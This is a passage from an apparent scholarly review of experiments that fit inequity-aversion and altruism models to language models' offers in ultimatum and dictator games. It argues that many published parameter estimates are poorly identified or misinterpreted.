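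Gemini 1.5 Pro mostly split the money evenly as dictator, but as ultimatum proposer it often offered the other player between $90 and $99. Xie and colleagues take this as a sign of strong altruism and an example of inconsistent behaviour, although a model that confused the two players' shares would make the same offers. The linear altruism model does not capture the change, with logit estimates for Gemini of 0.498 as dictator and 0.503 as proposer. The estimates for the other four flagship models, most of which offered half, are 1.000 as proposers.

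The reason is again that b = 0.5 attaches no value to how the money is divided. For an ultimatum proposer with that weight, the expected utility is $50 times the probability that the responder accepts, and an offer of $95 is at least as likely to be accepted as an offer of $50. A weight of 0.5 is therefore consistent both with giving nearly everything away as proposer and with splitting evenly as dictator. The CES fit does show a difference between the two roles. Gemini's error is lowest at a b of 0.3 to 0.4 as proposer, which puts most of the weight on the partner, and at 0.4 to 0.5 as dictator.

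## Ultimatum games fitted with inequity aversion

Inequity aversion can explain why a responder in the ultimatum game turns money down, whereas a weighted average of payoffs with positive weights cannot. Several teams have therefore fitted the Fehr–Schmidt function to language models' answers in this game. They estimate α, the dislike of being behind, from the responder's answers. Two teams also estimate β, the dislike of being ahead, from the proposer's offers, but this is much harder to justify.

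### What a lowest acceptable offer reveals

Set the sum to 1 and let s be the share offered to the responder. As before, a Fehr–Schmidt responder accepts when

s ≥ α / (1 + 2α),

and a researcher who observes the lowest acceptable share can turn the formula around:

α = s / (1 − 2s).

A threshold of 25% gives α = 0.5, and a threshold of one third gives α = 1. α then rises steeply, to 2 at a threshold of 40%, 4.5 at 45% and 24.5 at 49%. A responder who rejects every offer below half would have an infinite α. The responder accepts an even split at any α, because the two payoffs are equal. The responder also accepts offers above half as long as β is below 1.

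With coarse offers, the threshold gives only a range for α. Someone who accepts $3 out of $10 but rejects $2 has an α between 0.33 and 0.75.

A single deliberate rejection of a positive offer contradicts both the maximin–efficiency model and linear altruism with b between 0 and 1, unless the researcher adds reciprocity, as Charness and Rabin did. Rotemberg's *Minimally Acceptable Altruism and the Ultimatum Game* takes a similar approach. It assumes that people are altruistic but become angry at others who fall short of a minimum of altruism, and shows that this can account for the human results in both ultimatum and dictator games. A threshold of 25% could then reflect how much stinginess the responder tolerates rather than a dislike of unequal payoffs. If a random device made the offer, a Fehr–Schmidt responder would still reject it, but Rotemberg's responder would have no reason to, because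 no proposer had been stingy.

Acceptance is even less informative, because a selfish responder, a linear altruist and a maximin–efficiency chooser would all take $1 out of $100. An acceptance threshold near zero is therefore evidence against a large α, but it does not show whether the responder cares about the proposer.

### Why a proposer's offer reveals little about β

A Fehr–Schmidt proposer who knows the responder's threshold faces a dictator's choice, except that the minimum is the lowest acceptable offer instead of zero. The proposer offers that minimum if β is below 1/2 and half the total if β is above 1/2, so the offer shows only which side of 1/2 β is on.

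A proposer who does not know the responder's threshold has to weigh each offer by its chance of acceptance, and the offer then no longer gives even limited information about β. Suppose responders' thresholds are spread evenly between zero and one half, so that an offer of s (up to one half) is accepted with probability 2s. A purely selfish proposer expects to earn 2s·(1 − s), which is largest at s = 1/2. A proposer with a β of 0.3 or 0.8 would also offer half. An even offer is therefore compatible with every β that Fehr and Schmidt allow, including zero, and GPT-4's even offers in the earlier experiments fitted a selfish proposer for the same reason.

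### Two estimates of α and β

*LLM economicus?* (Ross, Kim and Lo, 2024) contains the first Fehr–Schmidt estimates for a range of language models. The study covers nine models, including GPT-4, Claude 2.1 and several versions of Meta's LLaMa 2. Each model played both proposer and responder in ultimatum games over $2 to $10, with offers in whole dollars and 100 samples per setting. The prompts asked for the offer or decision, a calculation of both payoffs and a reason. The analysis includes only the six models that calculated the payoffs correctly often enough.

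Ross and colleagues estimated each model's α as a responder by putting the smallest offer it accepted more than half the time into the formula for α. This is a sound use of the data, and most of the models had a lower α than humans. The exception is LLaMa 2 13B, which rejected every offer, including an even split. No α, however large, would make a responder reject an even split, so that model's answers contradict the Fehr–Schmidt function. Ross and colleagues instead describe its α as extremely large and leave it off their chart.

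The proposer's β is set to one minus the average share offered. The table applies this formula to the reported average offers.

| Language model | Average offer | β by the formula |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 Turbo | 62% | 0.38 |
| LLaMa 2 13B | 56% | 0.44 |
| Gemini 1.0 Pro | 51% | 0.49 |
| Claude 2.1 | 50% | 0.50 |
| GPT-4 Turbo | 47% | 0.53 |
| GPT-4 | 46% | 0.54 |

The estimates of β, the dislike of being ahead, rank the models backwards. GPT-3.5 Turbo offers the most but gets the lowest β. A proposer who offered nothing would get β = 1, the strongest aversion on the scale, and one who gave everything away would get β = 0.

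The formula for β comes from a modified dictator game, not an ultimatum game. Ross and colleagues cite a method by Blanco, Engelmann and Normann, whose working paper, *A Within-Subject Analysis of Other-Regarding Preferences* (2010), estimates α from ultimatum responders and β from the modified dictator game. The dictator chooses repeatedly between (20, 0) and an equal pair (x, x), in pounds, with x running from 0 to 20. A Fehr–Schmidt dictator is indifferent when 20 − 20β = x, so β = 1 − x/20. Someone who switches to the equal pair at £8 each gives up £12 to remove the gap and has a β of 0.6. A low switching point x indicates strong aversion to being ahead, but a low ultimatum offer does not, so the formula fails when an offer is substituted for x. Blanco and colleagues designed the modified game because even the standard dictator game does not give a point estimate of β.

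Ross and colleagues conclude that language models are less averse than people to their own disadvantage and more averse to the other player's. The claim about their own disadvantage rests on the responders' thresholds and may well be right for those models, but this calculation does not support the claim about the other player's.

Corazzini, Deriu and Guerzoni (2025), in *Decision and Gender Biases in Large Language Models*, repeated the exercise with Gemma-7B, a small open model from Google. They also used pools from 2 to 10 and 100 repetitions per setting. They estimate α ≈ 0.454 and β ≈ 0.542, and compare these with human values of 0.6 to 1.0 for α and 0.2 to 0.3 for β. In people, α is usually larger than β. They interpret the reversal as a sign that language models put more weight on avoiding an excessive advantage than on rejecting unfair offers.

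The paper reports that Gemma's acceptance threshold is close to 1 and that it accepts any positive offer. If offers are in whole dollars, a responder who accepts everything above zero has a measured threshold of $1, and the formula then gives α = 1/(P − 2) for a pool of P dollars. The same behaviour therefore gives an α of 0.125 for a $10 pool and 0.5 for a $4 pool. Each figure is only an upper limit, since a responder with α = 0 would accept the dollar as well. If Gemma does accept $1 out of $10, its α is between 0 and 0.125, well below the published estimate.

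If Ross and colleagues used this formula, the β of 0.542 corresponds to an average offer of 45.8%. They report offers of 46% to 48% for other versions of the prompt, which suggests that they did use it. Because offers are in whole dollars, a proposer who split every pool from $2 to $10 as evenly as possible and kept the odd dollar would offer 45.6% on average, for a β of 0.544. The offers behind Gemma's supposed guilt are thus hardly distinguishable from even splits with rounding, and an even split in this game is consistent with any β.

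Corazzini and colleagues also had Gemma play as a man named Joseph or a woman named Kelly. Female proposers had a slightly higher β, which the researchers interpret as a more other-regarding orientation, but under the formula a higher β means a slightly lower average offer. The thresholds barely differed, at about 1.52 for male responders and 1.46 for female ones.

An α fitted to responders' thresholds can also change with the prompt. *Sparks of Rationality* (2026) gave language models every unfair offer from $1 to just under half of the sum, and most models rejected more offers when the prompt induced sadness or disgust. The payoffs stayed the same, so a fixed α does not explain the change.

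### Six models and four stakes

*How Does AI Distribute the Pie?* (Araujo and Uhlig, 2026) reports a larger experiment with language models in both roles, but doesn't fit α or β. Araujo and Uhlig tested GPT-5 mini through OpenAI's interface and ran five open models on a laptop. The sum was $10, $100, $1,000 or $10,000. The language model either played for itself or advised a person, and its opponent was either a person or another AI, giving four versions of each role. They aimed for at least 50 runs per combination and used no personas. Proposers had to state how much they would keep and offer, and responders had to state the lowest share they would accept. The last column of the table converts the responders' average threshold into α.

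| Language model | Average offer | Average lowest acceptable share | Implied α |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 mini | 7.5% | 0.2% | 0.00 |
| Gemma 3 27B | 23.2% | 11.8% | 0.15 |
| DeepSeek-R1 (32B version) | 33.1% | 16.5% | 0.25 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 44.1% | 10.0% | 0.12 |
| Mistral 7B | 62.3% | 46.7% | 7.1 |
| Llama 3.2 3B | 67.9% | 36.3% | 1.3 |

Four of the six models have thresholds that imply little or no aversion to being behind. The other two have high values of α, which need more careful interpretation. For Mistral, the average threshold is uncertain by less than one percentage point either way, but α could still be anywhere from about 5.5 to about 10. The small Llama's α of 1.3 matches none of its behaviour. It usually asks for at least half, which would require an infinite α, but it accepts very little when it plays for itself against another AI.

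Araujo and Uhlig sort the answers into three patterns. In "Spock mode", a model keeps nearly everything as proposer and accepts nearly anything as responder. In "human mode", it makes fair offers and rejects low ones. In "altruistic mode", which appears mainly among proposers, it gives away well over half. The same model can move between these patterns. In a regression that sets the sum at $10, Llama 3.3 70B offers about 92% when it plays for itself against another AI and about 20% when it advises a person. GPT-5 mini stays closest to Spock mode, but when playing for itself, it offers about 18% to a person and 7% to an AI.

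The utility functions also make different predictions about the effect of higher stakes. In the Fehr–Schmidt function, multiplying all payoffs by a thousand multiplies the utility of every option by a thousand, so the lowest acceptable share does not change. Scaling the payoffs also leaves the best choices unchanged under linear altruism, CES utility and the maximin–efficiency model. Under ERC, the lowest acceptable share can fall as the stakes rise. With the example function used earlier, x − 400·(s − 1/2)², it is 40% of $10, 25% of $100, 7% of $1,000 and 1% of $10,000, because the dollar amounts grow while the penalty for an unequal share stays the same.

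DeepSeek's threshold falls from about 24% at $10 to about 4% at $10,000, and Gemma's from about 20% to 3%. The Fehr–Schmidt model can fit DeepSeek only if α falls from 0.45 to 0.04 as the sum grows. ERC can account for this kind of decline, but it does not help with GPT-5 mini and Mistral, whose thresholds hardly respond to the stakes, or with the large Llama, whose threshold rises slightly.

Araujo and Uhlig also calculate how much of the attainable payoff the proposers forgo. They assume that human responders accept offers of 25% or more and reject lower ones. For AI responders, they use the model's own average threshold in the same situation. A proposer who offers a person half therefore forgoes a third of the attainable payoff, getting 50 when 75 was possible. When the large Llama plays for itself against a person, it forgoes about 97% because it gives nearly everything away.

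A proposer can also forgo this much by offering too little. GPT-5 mini loses 96% when it advises a person who faces an AI. Its average offer at $10 there is about 0.7%, while its own average threshold as responder is about 0.8%, so the calculation counts most of its offers as rejected. A high figure in this column may therefore come from generous offers or from offers just below the threshold. Araujo and Uhlig are right that these proposers do not maximise their expected payoff under the assumed thresholds, but the figures do not show what they maximise instead.

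Many of the models' explanations treat a rejected offer as the main danger and recommend conceding money to avoid it. They mention fairness most often as a way to get the offer accepted. In one case, Mistral advised a person to keep $1 and give $9 to an AI to avoid ending up with nothing. Other explanations are confused. Some call the game zero-sum, for example, or appeal to tit-for-tat even though the game has only one round. Araujo and Uhlig warn that these explanations do not reliably show how a model reached its offer. They suspect that the generosity comes from training on human feedback, which rewards politeness, but they do not compare any model before and after that training.

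### Offers above half

Human proposers almost never offer more than half, as Fehr and Schmidt note in their summary of the evidence. Mistral and the small Llama do so on average. If s is above one half, a Fehr–Schmidt proposer is behind, and the utility of an accepted offer is

(1 − s) − α(2s − 1).

The proposer's utility equals 1/2 at the even split and falls by 1 + 2α for each unit of s beyond it. Any Fehr–Schmidt responder accepts an even split, so a proposer with α at zero or above has no reason to offer more. This holds for any β, which affects only a player who is ahead.

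One could try to save the theory by assuming that the proposer doubts an even split will be accepted, but those doubts would have to be severe. A selfish proposer prefers offering 60% to offering half only if the even split's chance of acceptance is less than four fifths of the higher offer's chance. To prefer offering 90%, it must think the even split is less than a fifth as likely to be accepted as the higher offer. Any dislike of being behind makes such offers even less attractive. Once the offered share s exceeds (1 + α)/(1 + 2α), which is two thirds when α = 1, the proposer's utility from acceptance is negative and it would prefer to have its offer rejected.

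A Fehr–Schmidt player therefore never proposes to keep a share that it would reject as responder, since the alternative in both roles is (0, 0). Mistral violates this on average, proposing to keep about 38% for itself but demanding 47% as responder. The small Llama violates it within a single situation. When it plays for itself against a person, it offers more than 80% of the money but demands at least half as responder. A fixed function of the two payoffs cannot produce both answers. Reciprocity could, because a small share may seem insulting when somebody else proposes it but not when the player chose it. A model that follows different habits in differently worded prompts could also produce both answers.

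Linear altruism allows offers above half, but if b is below 1/2, the proposer values a dollar more when the partner gets it and should offer everything. The same player should also give away the whole sum as dictator. An offer of 68% fits only as noise, or if b is exactly 1/2, when the proposer cares only whether the offer is accepted. CES utility can favor offers between half and everything. With b = 0.4 and r = 1/2, the best division gives the partner about 69%, and a dictator with these preferences would give the same amount.

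Fear of rejection also complicates this. Take a linear altruist with b = 0.55, who would keep everything as dictator. An accepted even split is worth 0.50 to this proposer, and an accepted offer of 90% is worth 0.46. If the proposer believes that the responder will accept an even split nine times out of ten and a 90% offer every time, the expected utilities are 0.45 and 0.46, so it offers 90%. A very generous offer could therefore come from a proposer who, as dictator, would give everything, 69% or nothing. A researcher has to remove the responder's veto to find out which of these a language model resembles.

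### The same models without the veto

Polachek, Romano and Tonguc (2026), in *Strategic Reasoning and Sensitivity to Stakes in the Dictator and Ultimatum Games*, had ten language models play both roles. The researchers took their instructions from an experiment that Andersen and colleagues ran in villages in Northeast India with four sums from 20 to 20,000 rupees, and added a fifth of 200,000. Each model answered 150 times per condition. In the prompts, the researchers told the model to respond as if human, promised payment in cash and explained that the smallest possible offer would earn the proposer the most. The human proposers in India, who had read similar advice, offered 19% on average.

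The table shows simple averages over the five stakes.

| Language model | Share given as dictator | Share offered as proposer |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.1 | 34% | 45% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 22% | 37% |
| GPT-3.5 Turbo | 15% | 25% |
| Opus 4.1 | 3% | 19% |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 0% | 4% |
| Sonnet 4.5 | 41% | 37% |
| GPT-4o | 46% | 35% |
| GPT-4 | 49% | 22% |
| Kimi K1.5 | 35% | 5% |
| Gemini 1.5 Pro | 7% | 2% |

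The model names here follow the paper's text, which has GPT-5.1 and Claude Opus 4.1. The paper's list of the versions queried has GPT-5 and Claude Opus 4.5 instead.

For the first five models, the dictator share is the better measure of concern for the partner, and the rest of the proposer's offer is probably strategic. Opus is the clearest case. It offers 19% as proposer but gives only 3% as dictator, so most of its offer seems intended to avoid rejection. Because 19% matches the human average, a researcher with only ultimatum data might credit Opus with a human-like sense of fairness. GPT-5.1 retains more of its generosity as dictator, giving away a third of the money even though the partner cannot reject the split.

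DeepSeek-R1 writes out its reasoning before it answers, and the two examples that Polachek and colleagues print show where its beliefs about acceptance may come from. The reasoning cites findings that people often reject offers below 20% and that proposers tend to offer 30% to 50%, and weighs them against the advice to offer one rupee. In the first example the model settles on 5 rupees out of 20, although its most common offer was one rupee. Because the reasoning is about what the responder will accept, a β estimated from these offers would measure, at least in part, what the model has learned about earlier experiments.

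The other five models give *less* when the partner can reject, which none of the utility functions considered so far can explain. Suppose a player's favourite gift as dictator is 40%. The player likes any smaller gift no better, and a smaller offer is no more likely to be accepted in the ultimatum game, so the player has no reason to offer less than 40% as proposer. This holds for any function of the two payoffs, provided that the player likes its favourite division at least as much as (0, 0) and believes that larger offers are no less likely to be accepted.

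Polachek and colleagues conclude that these models do not grasp the difference between the games, but the prompts suggest another explanation. The dictator prompt contains two sentences of advice to offer the minimum. The proposer prompt contains a longer argument that a responder who wants money should accept any positive offer, so the proposer should offer as little as possible. A model that follows this argument will offer less as proposer for a reason unrelated to the veto. Kimi offered exactly one rupee in all 300 answers at a stake of 20 rupees and in all 300 at 200 rupees. When Polachek and colleagues added a second instruction to respond as a human near the end of the prompt, Kimi's offers rose by an estimated 30 percentage points and Opus's by about 21, while Sonnet's fell by about 7.

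If the proposer's prompt lowers offers more than the dictator's prompt does, the strategic part of the first five models' offers is larger than it appears in the table. The comparison would isolate that part better if the two prompts differed only in whether the recipient can veto the offer.

The experiment also varied wealth by telling the model in half the prompts that it already had 493 rupees. An inequity-averse player who counted this money as part of its lead should offer the same amount or more. Most models offered less, with an estimated drop of about 15 points for GPT-4 and Kimi. Andersen and colleagues found no significant effect of wealth in people.

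As the stakes rose from 20 to 20,000 rupees, the human proposers' average offer fell from 24% to 12%. Among the models, only Gemini 1.5 Pro's offer declines steadily, and it starts at 6%. Most of the others' offers rise and fall with no obvious pattern, even in the dictator game, where beliefs about rejection don't matter. There, GPT-5.1 gives 46% of 20 rupees, 13% of 2,000 and 47% of 200,000. Sonnet 4.5 gives exactly half of 20, 200 and 200,000 rupees in every answer, but exactly a fifth of 2,000. Fehr–Schmidt preferences allow both the even splits and the gift of a fifth only if β is exactly 1/2. ERC lets the share change with the stakes, but in the example function the share can only fall as the sum grows, while Sonnet's returns to half at the largest sum.

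## Dictator allocations and the meaning of an even split

An ultimatum offer reflects both generosity and a guess about what the responder will accept. A dictator's gift involves no such guess, so it should be better evidence of a dislike of unequal payoffs. *What Do LLMs Want?* (Cook, Kazinnik and colleagues, 2026), a US Federal Reserve working paper, fits the Fehr–Schmidt function to dictator choices. It reports that most of the language models tested offer close to half, and that their estimated aversion to inequality is stronger than in typical experiments with people.

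### Two games and three wordings

All ten models have openly available weights. They are Google's Gemma 3, OLMo 2 from the Allen Institute for AI, three Mistral models, three versions of Microsoft's Phi 4, and Meta's Llama 4 Scout and Maverick. Cook and colleagues left out closed models such as GPT-4 and Claude so others could repeat the work.

Their dictator game is unusual in that Player B can accept or reject the share of the pot that Player A offers, but if B rejects it, A keeps the whole pot. A loses nothing from a rejection, so a selfish A offers zero. As a benchmark, they also ran a "pie game", in which A cuts the pot into two parts and B chooses which one to take. Even a selfish A should cut the pot in half in this game, and the models mostly did. Both games are constant-sum, so neither can show whether the models prefer larger totals.

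Each model received the dictator game in three wordings. In the first-person version, the model divides the pot with the user. In the third-person version, it is "Player A" and faces "Player B". In the last version, it advises Player A. The table gives average offers, calculated from the published regression coefficients for prompts that did not ask for a rationale.

| Language model | Advising Player A | First person | Third person |
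|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3 | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 2% | 20% | 2% |
| Llama 4 Scout | 1% | 46% | 45% |
| Mistral Small 3.1 | 1% | 16% | 44% |
| Mistral Small 3.2 | 6% | 29% | 51% |
| Mistral v0.3 | 44% | 49% | 49% |
| OLMo 2 | 53% | 51% | 54% |
| Phi 4 | 52% | 54% | 45% |
| Phi 4 Reasoning | 30% | 36% | 44% |
| Phi 4 Reasoning Plus | 35% | 34% | 47% |

Most models offer a roughly even split only in the third-person version, where eight of the ten offer between 44% and 54% on average. Four do so in the first-person version, and three as advisers.

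Cook and colleagues attribute the low offers under the adviser wording to the role. But of the three prompts, only the adviser prompt includes a reminder that Player A's objective is to get as many points as possible. Scout and the two Mistral Small models may simply be following that instruction.

The three models that ignore the goal they are given are Mistral v0.3, OLMo 2 and Phi 4, which advise a player who wants as many points as possible to give away about half the pot. The models have no payoff of their own here, so a preference for equality could explain this advice only if it extended to two strangers and overrode the stated goal. A simpler explanation seems to be that these models misread the game, or that they answer "half" to most questions about dividing a pot.

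There is some evidence that the models misread the game. Phi 4's explanation for offering 40% was that people commonly accept offers of 40% to 50%. Gemma 3 offered almost nothing, and its explanation was that it was betting on the other player accepting something rather than nothing. Both explanations fit the ultimatum game, but in this game a rejection would have given the models everything.

### The fitted parameters

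Let p be the share of the pot that the dictator offers. The Fehr–Schmidt utility of that offer is then

U = (1 − p) − β·max(1 − 2p, 0) − α·max(2p − 1, 0),

where β is the dislike of being ahead and α the dislike of being behind, as before. (Cook and colleagues use the two letters the other way round.) They restrict offers to tenths of the pot, add logit noise with a free noise parameter t, and search for the values of α, β and t that make the observed offers most probable. The table converts their published logarithms into ordinary numbers. The last column is a calculation explained below.

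| Language model | β (ahead) | α (behind) | β that fits equally well with α = 0 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 4 Maverick | 0.17 | 3.30 | 0.46 |
| Phi 4 | 1.48 | 1.82 | 0.71 |
| Mistral Small 3.1 | 1.53 | 2.09 | 0.70 |
| Phi 4 Reasoning | 1.63 | 1.72 | 0.75 |
| Mistral v0.3 | 1.81 | 1.66 | 0.80 |
| Phi 4 Reasoning Plus | 2.02 | 1.86 | 0.82 |
| Mistral Small 3.2 | 2.32 | 1.75 | 0.90 |
| Llama 4 Scout | 2.59 | 2.29 | 0.87 |
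| OLMo 2 | 3.68 | 1.10 | 1.49 |
| Humans | 0.42 | 0.49 | |

Gemma 3 is missing because it always offered zero, which left nothing to estimate. The human values come from a meta-analysis by Nunnari and Pozzi. Cook and colleagues do not say whether they swapped the meta-analysis's labels to match their own, which are reversed, but the two human values are so close that swapping them would make little difference.

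Every fitted model except Maverick has a β above 1, which Fehr and Schmidt ruled out as implausible. With OLMo 2's β of 3.68, the division (60, 40) has a utility of 60 − 3.68·20, or about −14, so OLMo 2 should prefer both players getting nothing to this division. That preference would be remarkable, but the experiment never offered an option that could reveal it.

### What the offers identify

The size of these numbers turns out to be arbitrary. In a constant-sum game, each extra dollar kept raises the dictator's own payoff by one and changes the gap by two, always together. The data therefore can't separate a liking for money from a dislike of the gap. For offers below half, utility rises with p at the rate 2β − 1, and for offers above half it falls at the rate 1 + 2α. The logit rule divides utilities by t, so the probability of every offer depends on only two quantities:

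A = (2β − 1)/t and B = (1 + 2α)/t.

The three parameters t, α and β have to be estimated from two numbers, A and B. For any value of t, some α and β give the same A and B, and therefore exactly the same fit.

For Phi 4, the published values are β = 1.48, α = 1.82 and t = 0.31. The values β = 0.81, α = 0.24 and t = 0.10 give each offer the same probability as the published values do. So do β = 0.71, α = 0 and t = 0.07, which describe a dictator who does not mind being behind. The last column of the table gives this second conversion for each model. Because all these values fit equally well, the ones a search for the best fit returns can depend on where it starts. The published bootstrap standard errors are small for most models, but they come from repeating the estimate on resampled data, which doesn't reveal that other values would fit just as well.

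Letting α fall below zero makes w_behind positive. With t = 0.05, Phi 4's offers fit w_ahead = 0.66 and w_behind = 0.13. Those are the partner weights of a maximin–efficiency chooser with λ of about 0.75 and δ of about 0.8. The same approach works for every fitted model except OLMo 2, which too often offers more than half. Cook and colleagues could not have found this solution because they report the logarithm of α, which is defined only when α is positive.

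The data identify only whether β is above or below 1/2, so it has no point estimate. It is above 1/2 for eight models and below it for Maverick, the same bound that the plain dictator game gives. The data do not identify α. The only information about it comes from offers above half, which a Fehr–Schmidt dictator makes only by mistake. Maverick has the largest α in the table because it mostly offers little or nothing and so rarely makes that mistake.

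Cook and colleagues fitted only the Fehr–Schmidt function. The offers they report are evidence against linear altruism, under which utility cannot peak at an even split. But the offers don't distinguish between inequity aversion and maximin–efficiency, and CES utility with equal weights on both players' payoffs would also peak at an even split.

Cook and colleagues give two reasons for thinking that inequity aversion describes the models well. First, offers do not depend on the size of the pot, but this would also be true under linear altruism, CES, maximin–efficiency or a habit of answering "half". Second, the estimated noise is small. But the noise parameter t can only be interpreted together with α and β, and the fitted distribution for Phi 4 is quite noisy, with a probability of about 42% for an exactly even split. Later in the paper, they also remark that the Fehr–Schmidt model is flexible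 enough to rationalise essentially any behaviour in this game.

A weaker version of the comparison with people still holds. The average human β of 0.42 is below 1/2, so a dictator with that value keeps everything, while eight of the models behave as if their β were above 1/2. Models that give half are more generous than human dictators, who give about 28% on average according to a meta-analysis by Engel, but the experiment cannot show how much more averse to inequality these models are. This greater generosity does not extend to all language models. Polachek and colleagues found that only four of their ten models were consistently more generous than the human players in their comparison, while two were consistently less generous and the other four varied with the stakes.

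### Rewording, personas and steering

The wording of the prompt can even change whether β is above or below 1/2. If β were exactly 1/2, the logit rule would make every offer from zero to half equally likely, so the average offer would be at least 25%. Mistral Small 3.1 offers an average of 44% in the third-person version, which puts β above 1/2. In the first-person version, which has the same payoffs, it offers an average of 16%, or about 22% when the prompt asks for a rationale, which puts β below 1/2. A wish to please the user would be an odd explanation for the lower offers, since the user receives them.

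Cook and colleagues then disguised the game more thoroughly, using a technique they call prompt masking. In one version, a user back from Japan wants to sell leftover yen to an acquaintance and asks what discount to offer. In another, a landlord can reduce a tenant's rent. In a third, a currency trader can sell a position to an institutional buyer below the market price. If the buyer or tenant refuses, the seller still gets the full value and the landlord the full rent, so offering no discount always earns the most money.

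Offers generally fell. Both Llama 4 models' offers dropped to zero in the versions about currency, and the average discount for the yen was 16% for Phi 4 Reasoning and 13% for Phi 4 Reasoning Plus. OLMo 2 recommended 39%, or about 17% when it had to give reasons. Phi 4 stayed at 53%, which would have cost the user half the value of the yen. Gemma 3's offers rose from zero to 12% or 13% in the two versions about rent.

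If α and β were fixed preferences over payoffs, none of this should happen. However, the masks change more than the description. In the yen version, the money belongs to the user and the model only advises. In one of the rent versions, the model answers a tenant who wants to know how large a reduction the landlord will offer, so it makes a forecast instead of a choice. A discount of 10% or 20% could then be a sensible guess about rents and not evidence about fairness.

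Cook and colleagues suggest that the masks work partly by increasing social distance, which also lowers giving among people. One of their yen prompts tests this directly by replacing the acquaintance with the user's best friend and changing nothing else. The recommended discount changed by about two percentage points or less in each of the five models tested, and the effect was not significant. Their other explanation fits better, which is that masking makes the models rely less on information about published dictator and ultimatum experiments, as the models' written reasoning suggests.

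Personas had much less influence. The team took 60 fictional people from a public Nvidia dataset, with details such as age, education, occupation and place of residence, and collected around 25,000 answers per model. Differences between personas explained about 65% of the variation in Gemma 3's offers, but less than 6% for each of the other six models. For Gemma 3, the position of the persona description in the prompt also made a difference of about 18 percentage points on average.

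The other models' offers could reflect a stable preference that persists when the character changes, or a standard answer that the models only reword to suit the character. One example suggests the second explanation. Playing an accountant named Kathleen, Mistral Small 3.1 offered 45% and explained in professional language that this gave both parties an incentive to accept, which is again a reason that belongs to the ultimatum game. Generosity also varies a great deal from person to person, so a β that barely changes across 60 characters is unlike a human trait.

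The last intervention changes the model's internal activations directly. A *control vector* is the difference between a model's activations on two prompts that differ in one idea. Cook and colleagues used two versions of the currency trader story, one describing the model as a rationally optimising agent and the other as a fair and equitable one. They then added multiples of the control vector to the activations while the model played the ordinary dictator game. Steering towards self-interest moved offers towards zero, and steering towards fairness moved them towards half. At extreme strengths, even Gemma 3 made egalitarian offers.

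A vector built from one story changes choices in another, which suggests that the models represent fairness in a way that isn't tied to a single prompt. Steering can also move β to either side of 1/2 without changing the game, so the fitted value describes a model in one internal state. These results don't show which utility function is right, because "fair" and "half" go together in most of the texts that a model learns from, and the steering would look the same if the vector only strengthened that association.

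### Half as a number or a norm

An even split can come from a dislike of unequal payoffs. It can also come from choosing half because it is the most obvious division, which game theorists call a *focal point*, or from a learned norm that one ought to share equally in such situations.

*Do people expect different behavior from large language models* (2026), following Kimbrough and Vostroknutov, explains people's giving in the dictator game as the result of a psychological cost of departing from an equal split, which is the norm. The cost depends on how strongly the person tends to follow rules and on how far the division is from the norm. If the cost is proportional to that distance, this account is equivalent to the Fehr–Schmidt function, at least in a plain division of $100. A dictator who keeps $70 is $20 away from the norm and $40 ahead of the recipient, and the gap is always twice the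 distance. Data from this game therefore cannot distinguish following an equal-split norm from disliking inequality.

The spread of gifts does not help either. Ma (2024, *Can Machines Think Like Humans?*) ran 10,000 trials with each of ten models of that year, including GPT-4o and several sizes of Llama 3.1, Gemma 2 and Qwen 2.5. Each trial used a random persona with nine demographic traits and a personality type, and varied the stake and the relation to the recipient. For most models, gifts clustered at nothing and half of the stake. Human gifts are more spread out. In Engel's meta-analysis, which Ma uses for comparison, 36% of people gave nothing, 17% gave half and 5% gave everything.

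The linear Fehr–Schmidt function predicts two peaks in gifts, at zero and at half. This prediction fits human data poorly, so *Social preferences or moral concerns* (2025) avoids valuing money linearly. On gifts alone, Fehr–Schmidt fits Ma's language models better than it fits people. But two stock answers, "be selfish" and "be fair", would produce the same peaks.

Ma's other results make a stable β less plausible. The effects of the personas differed between model families and even between sizes of the same model. For instance, a higher household income went with larger gifts in the Gemma and Llama models but smaller ones in Phi 3 and Qwen. GPT-4o didn't match the pattern known from human studies on any of the demographic traits. The analysis includes only trials in which the model calculated the payoffs correctly. These made up 96% of trials for Llama 3.1 70B but only 5% for the smallest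 Qwen, so some of the comparisons between sizes use an unusual subset of answers.

Ma's design also could not separate halving the stake from equalising payoffs. Both players started with the same amount and the dictator received an extra stake to share, so giving half of it always equalised the final payoffs.

A habit of giving half can be distinguished from a preference for equal payoffs only in a game where the two lead to different choices. Dodivers and Rafai (2025), in *Uncovering the fairness of AI*, created such a game by multiplying the donation before it reached the recipient. They built on Brookins and DeBacker, who had found that ChatGPT-3.5 tends to give away half of its endowment and interpreted this as fairness. Suppose the dictator has $100 and the recipient gets four times whatever the dictator gives. An inequity-averse dictator who gives anything gives $20, since that leaves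 both with $80. A linear altruist gives everything or nothing, and the quadrupling makes giving everything more attractive. A dictator who habitually gives half still gives $50, keeping $50 while the recipient gets $200.

Dodivers and Rafai conclude that half was a focal point for ChatGPT-3.5, not an expression of fairness. The choices of the more advanced ChatGPT-4o fitted altruism better than inequity aversion. Their test could distinguish between these explanations, and inequity aversion was not the best one for either model, although an even split in the standard game would have suggested it for both. Both are OpenAI models of an earlier generation, and the same may not hold for OLMo 2 or Phi 4.

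Unequal starting positions would provide another test without changing the price of giving. If the recipient already holds $40 and the dictator divides $100, a gift of $30 leaves each player with $70, while a gift of $50 leaves the recipient $40 ahead. A dictator with β above 1/2 should give $30, while a habit of halving leads to $50. A norm could lead to either gift, depending on whether it applies to the pot or to the players' final amounts. The nearest evidence is the experiment by Polachek and colleagues. Most models in it offered less when they started with extra money, which inequity aversion does not predict.

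The experiments by Cook and colleagues offer some evidence on whether even splits reflect a norm of sharing or a preference for the number half. A sharing norm should apply in recognisable sharing games but not in a currency trade, which is how Scout behaves. A preference for half itself should persist when the story changes. Phi 4 comes closest to this, choosing about half in the pie game, in all three versions of the dictator game and in the sale of yen to an acquaintance. The explanation may well differ between models.

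### Features inside the network

*Understanding the Mechanism of Altruism in Large Language Models* (Zhang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) looked for the internal causes of giving in Llama 3.1 8B, a small model from 2024. With a neutral prompt, the model gave 46.4% of $100. It gave 22.1% when the prompt called it a "selfish" decision maker and 49.1% when the prompt called it "generous". A generous linear altruist would have given well over half, so for this model generosity seems to mean an even split.

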